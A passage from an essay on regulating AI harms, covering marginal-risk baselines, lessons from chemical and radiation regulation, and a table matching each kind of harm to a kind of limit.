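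There is a reasonable case for judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, an expensive filter on one more model may protect nobody. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Under a related principle, European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones.

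The baseline for AI risk rises with each new model. If every model is allowed to add 5% to the existing risk and does so, the total more than doubles after 15 models, although each developer could truthfully say that its own contribution was small. Ten companies releasing two models a year each would reach that point in nine months. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth in risk for this reason.

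A rival's weak safeguards also give a company less justification for lowering its own than they seem to. Williams and colleagues explain that, for deliberate misuse, lowering them is harmless only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. For accidents such as bad medical advice, lowering them exposes more people to a risky model. They compare the companies to five asbestos mines that employed the same worker, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each employer could say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

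Koessler and colleagues point out that if each company's baseline includes the systems it expects rivals to build, every company may act recklessly because it expects the others to. They also want increases in risk stated in absolute terms, since heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, and a 5% rise in each would therefore mean very different numbers of extra deaths.

The simplest remedy is a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world that has only 2023-level technology from comparisons with the most dangerous models now available, and recommends that developers state which they use. Only the first kind shows the accumulated rise in risk. Some practices have improved. According to GovAI, Anthropic's 2026 policy includes protections that the company will keep regardless of what competitors do. Mowshowitz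 explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's risk reports are also meant to describe total risk candidly, even when a model adds little to it.

### What environmental regulators learned

Bogen argues that the regulation of chemicals and radiation is a better guide for AI than the usual comparisons with nuclear weapons, electricity or social media. In both fields, some harms are sudden and others build up slowly, the science of measuring them is young, and the results are politically contested. The essay doesn't propose limits over several time windows, and its main example, PFAS, fits them poorly because these "forever chemicals" leave the body very slowly. If AI harms build up the same way, the long-term total matters most and a 15-minute limit adds little.

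One lesson about who decides does carry over. By the early 1980s, US agencies were producing very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. A 1983 National Research Council report, known as the Red Book, recommended that they separate risk assessment (judging how much harm a substance does and how certain the evidence is) from risk management (deciding what to do about it). Without that separation, officials may shape the science to suit a policy or present a political choice as a scientific result.

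In the scam example, risk assessment is working out that 17 messages in 15 minutes are unlikely to be due to chance, and risk management is deciding to switch off the feature at 80. If the same company does both in private, nobody outside it can tell whether it chose 80 because of the harm to victims or the loss of revenue.

The separation doesn't end the arguments. US radiation rules have long assumed that any dose adds some risk of cancer. According to Bogen, President Trump, without citing new evidence, ordered the nuclear regulator in May 2025 to reconsider that assumption and adopt fixed limits. Whoever chooses the assumption for low doses largely determines the limit. Bogen also cites the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who thought that refining estimates could become a permanent excuse for delay. The Grok images support his concern to some extent, since a crude count would have been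 enough to act on.

Bogen has reservations about the analogy. The number of chemicals to regulate is fairly limited and the physics of radiation doesn't change, whereas new AI models keep appearing and a small adjustment can make one much less safe. Unlike limits on industrial chemicals, limits on what AI systems may write also affect free expression. That concern is slight for scam messages but serious for political persuasion, where people disagree about whether an output is harmful or just an opinion.

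The experts at the AI Action Summit were wary of a different comparison, between AI and nuclear power or aviation, where regulators use precise probabilities. According to the OECD account of the discussion, AI systems are new and keep changing, there is little data on past incidents, and one system has too many uses for anyone to estimate all its risks. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

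The lack of data is a strong objection to stating the yearly chance of a catastrophe, but a weaker one to counting common harms, because a large service can collect thousands of examples in a month. The variety of uses is a problem for both, which is a good reason to set limits for one kind of harm at a time.

### Which limit for which harm?

The choice depends mainly on how much damage one output can do, whether the harm goes away, and whether anyone can count it.

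| Harm | Does it clear? | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Working help with a biological or chemical weapon | No, because people can keep and copy the instructions | Capability threshold before release, then a ceiling of zero and an "always notify" rule |
| Theft of a powerful model, or a developer's loss of control over one | Perhaps not | "Always notify", without waiting for harm |
| Scams and ordinary break-ins | Partly, since victims can change passwords but may not recover money | Window limits from 15 minutes to a day, plus a monthly total |
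| Sexual images of real adults without consent | Partly, since sites can delete images but copies may survive | Short window limits, limits per account, and a deadline for removal |
| Sexual images of children | Partly, for the same reason | Ceiling of zero |
| Delusions and emotional dependence | Unknown, and probably different for each person | Limits over weeks or months on the number of people affected, with a fixed baseline |
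| Small, repeated unfairness, such as a hiring system that ranks some applicants too low | Slowly, if at all | Limit on the long-term total, checked by regular audits |
| Misuse of openly released models | The release is permanent, though some of the resulting harms clear | Tests and data filtering before release, then downstream counts |
| The same harm from many companies' services | Depends on the harm | Ambient limit on the total, divided among the companies |
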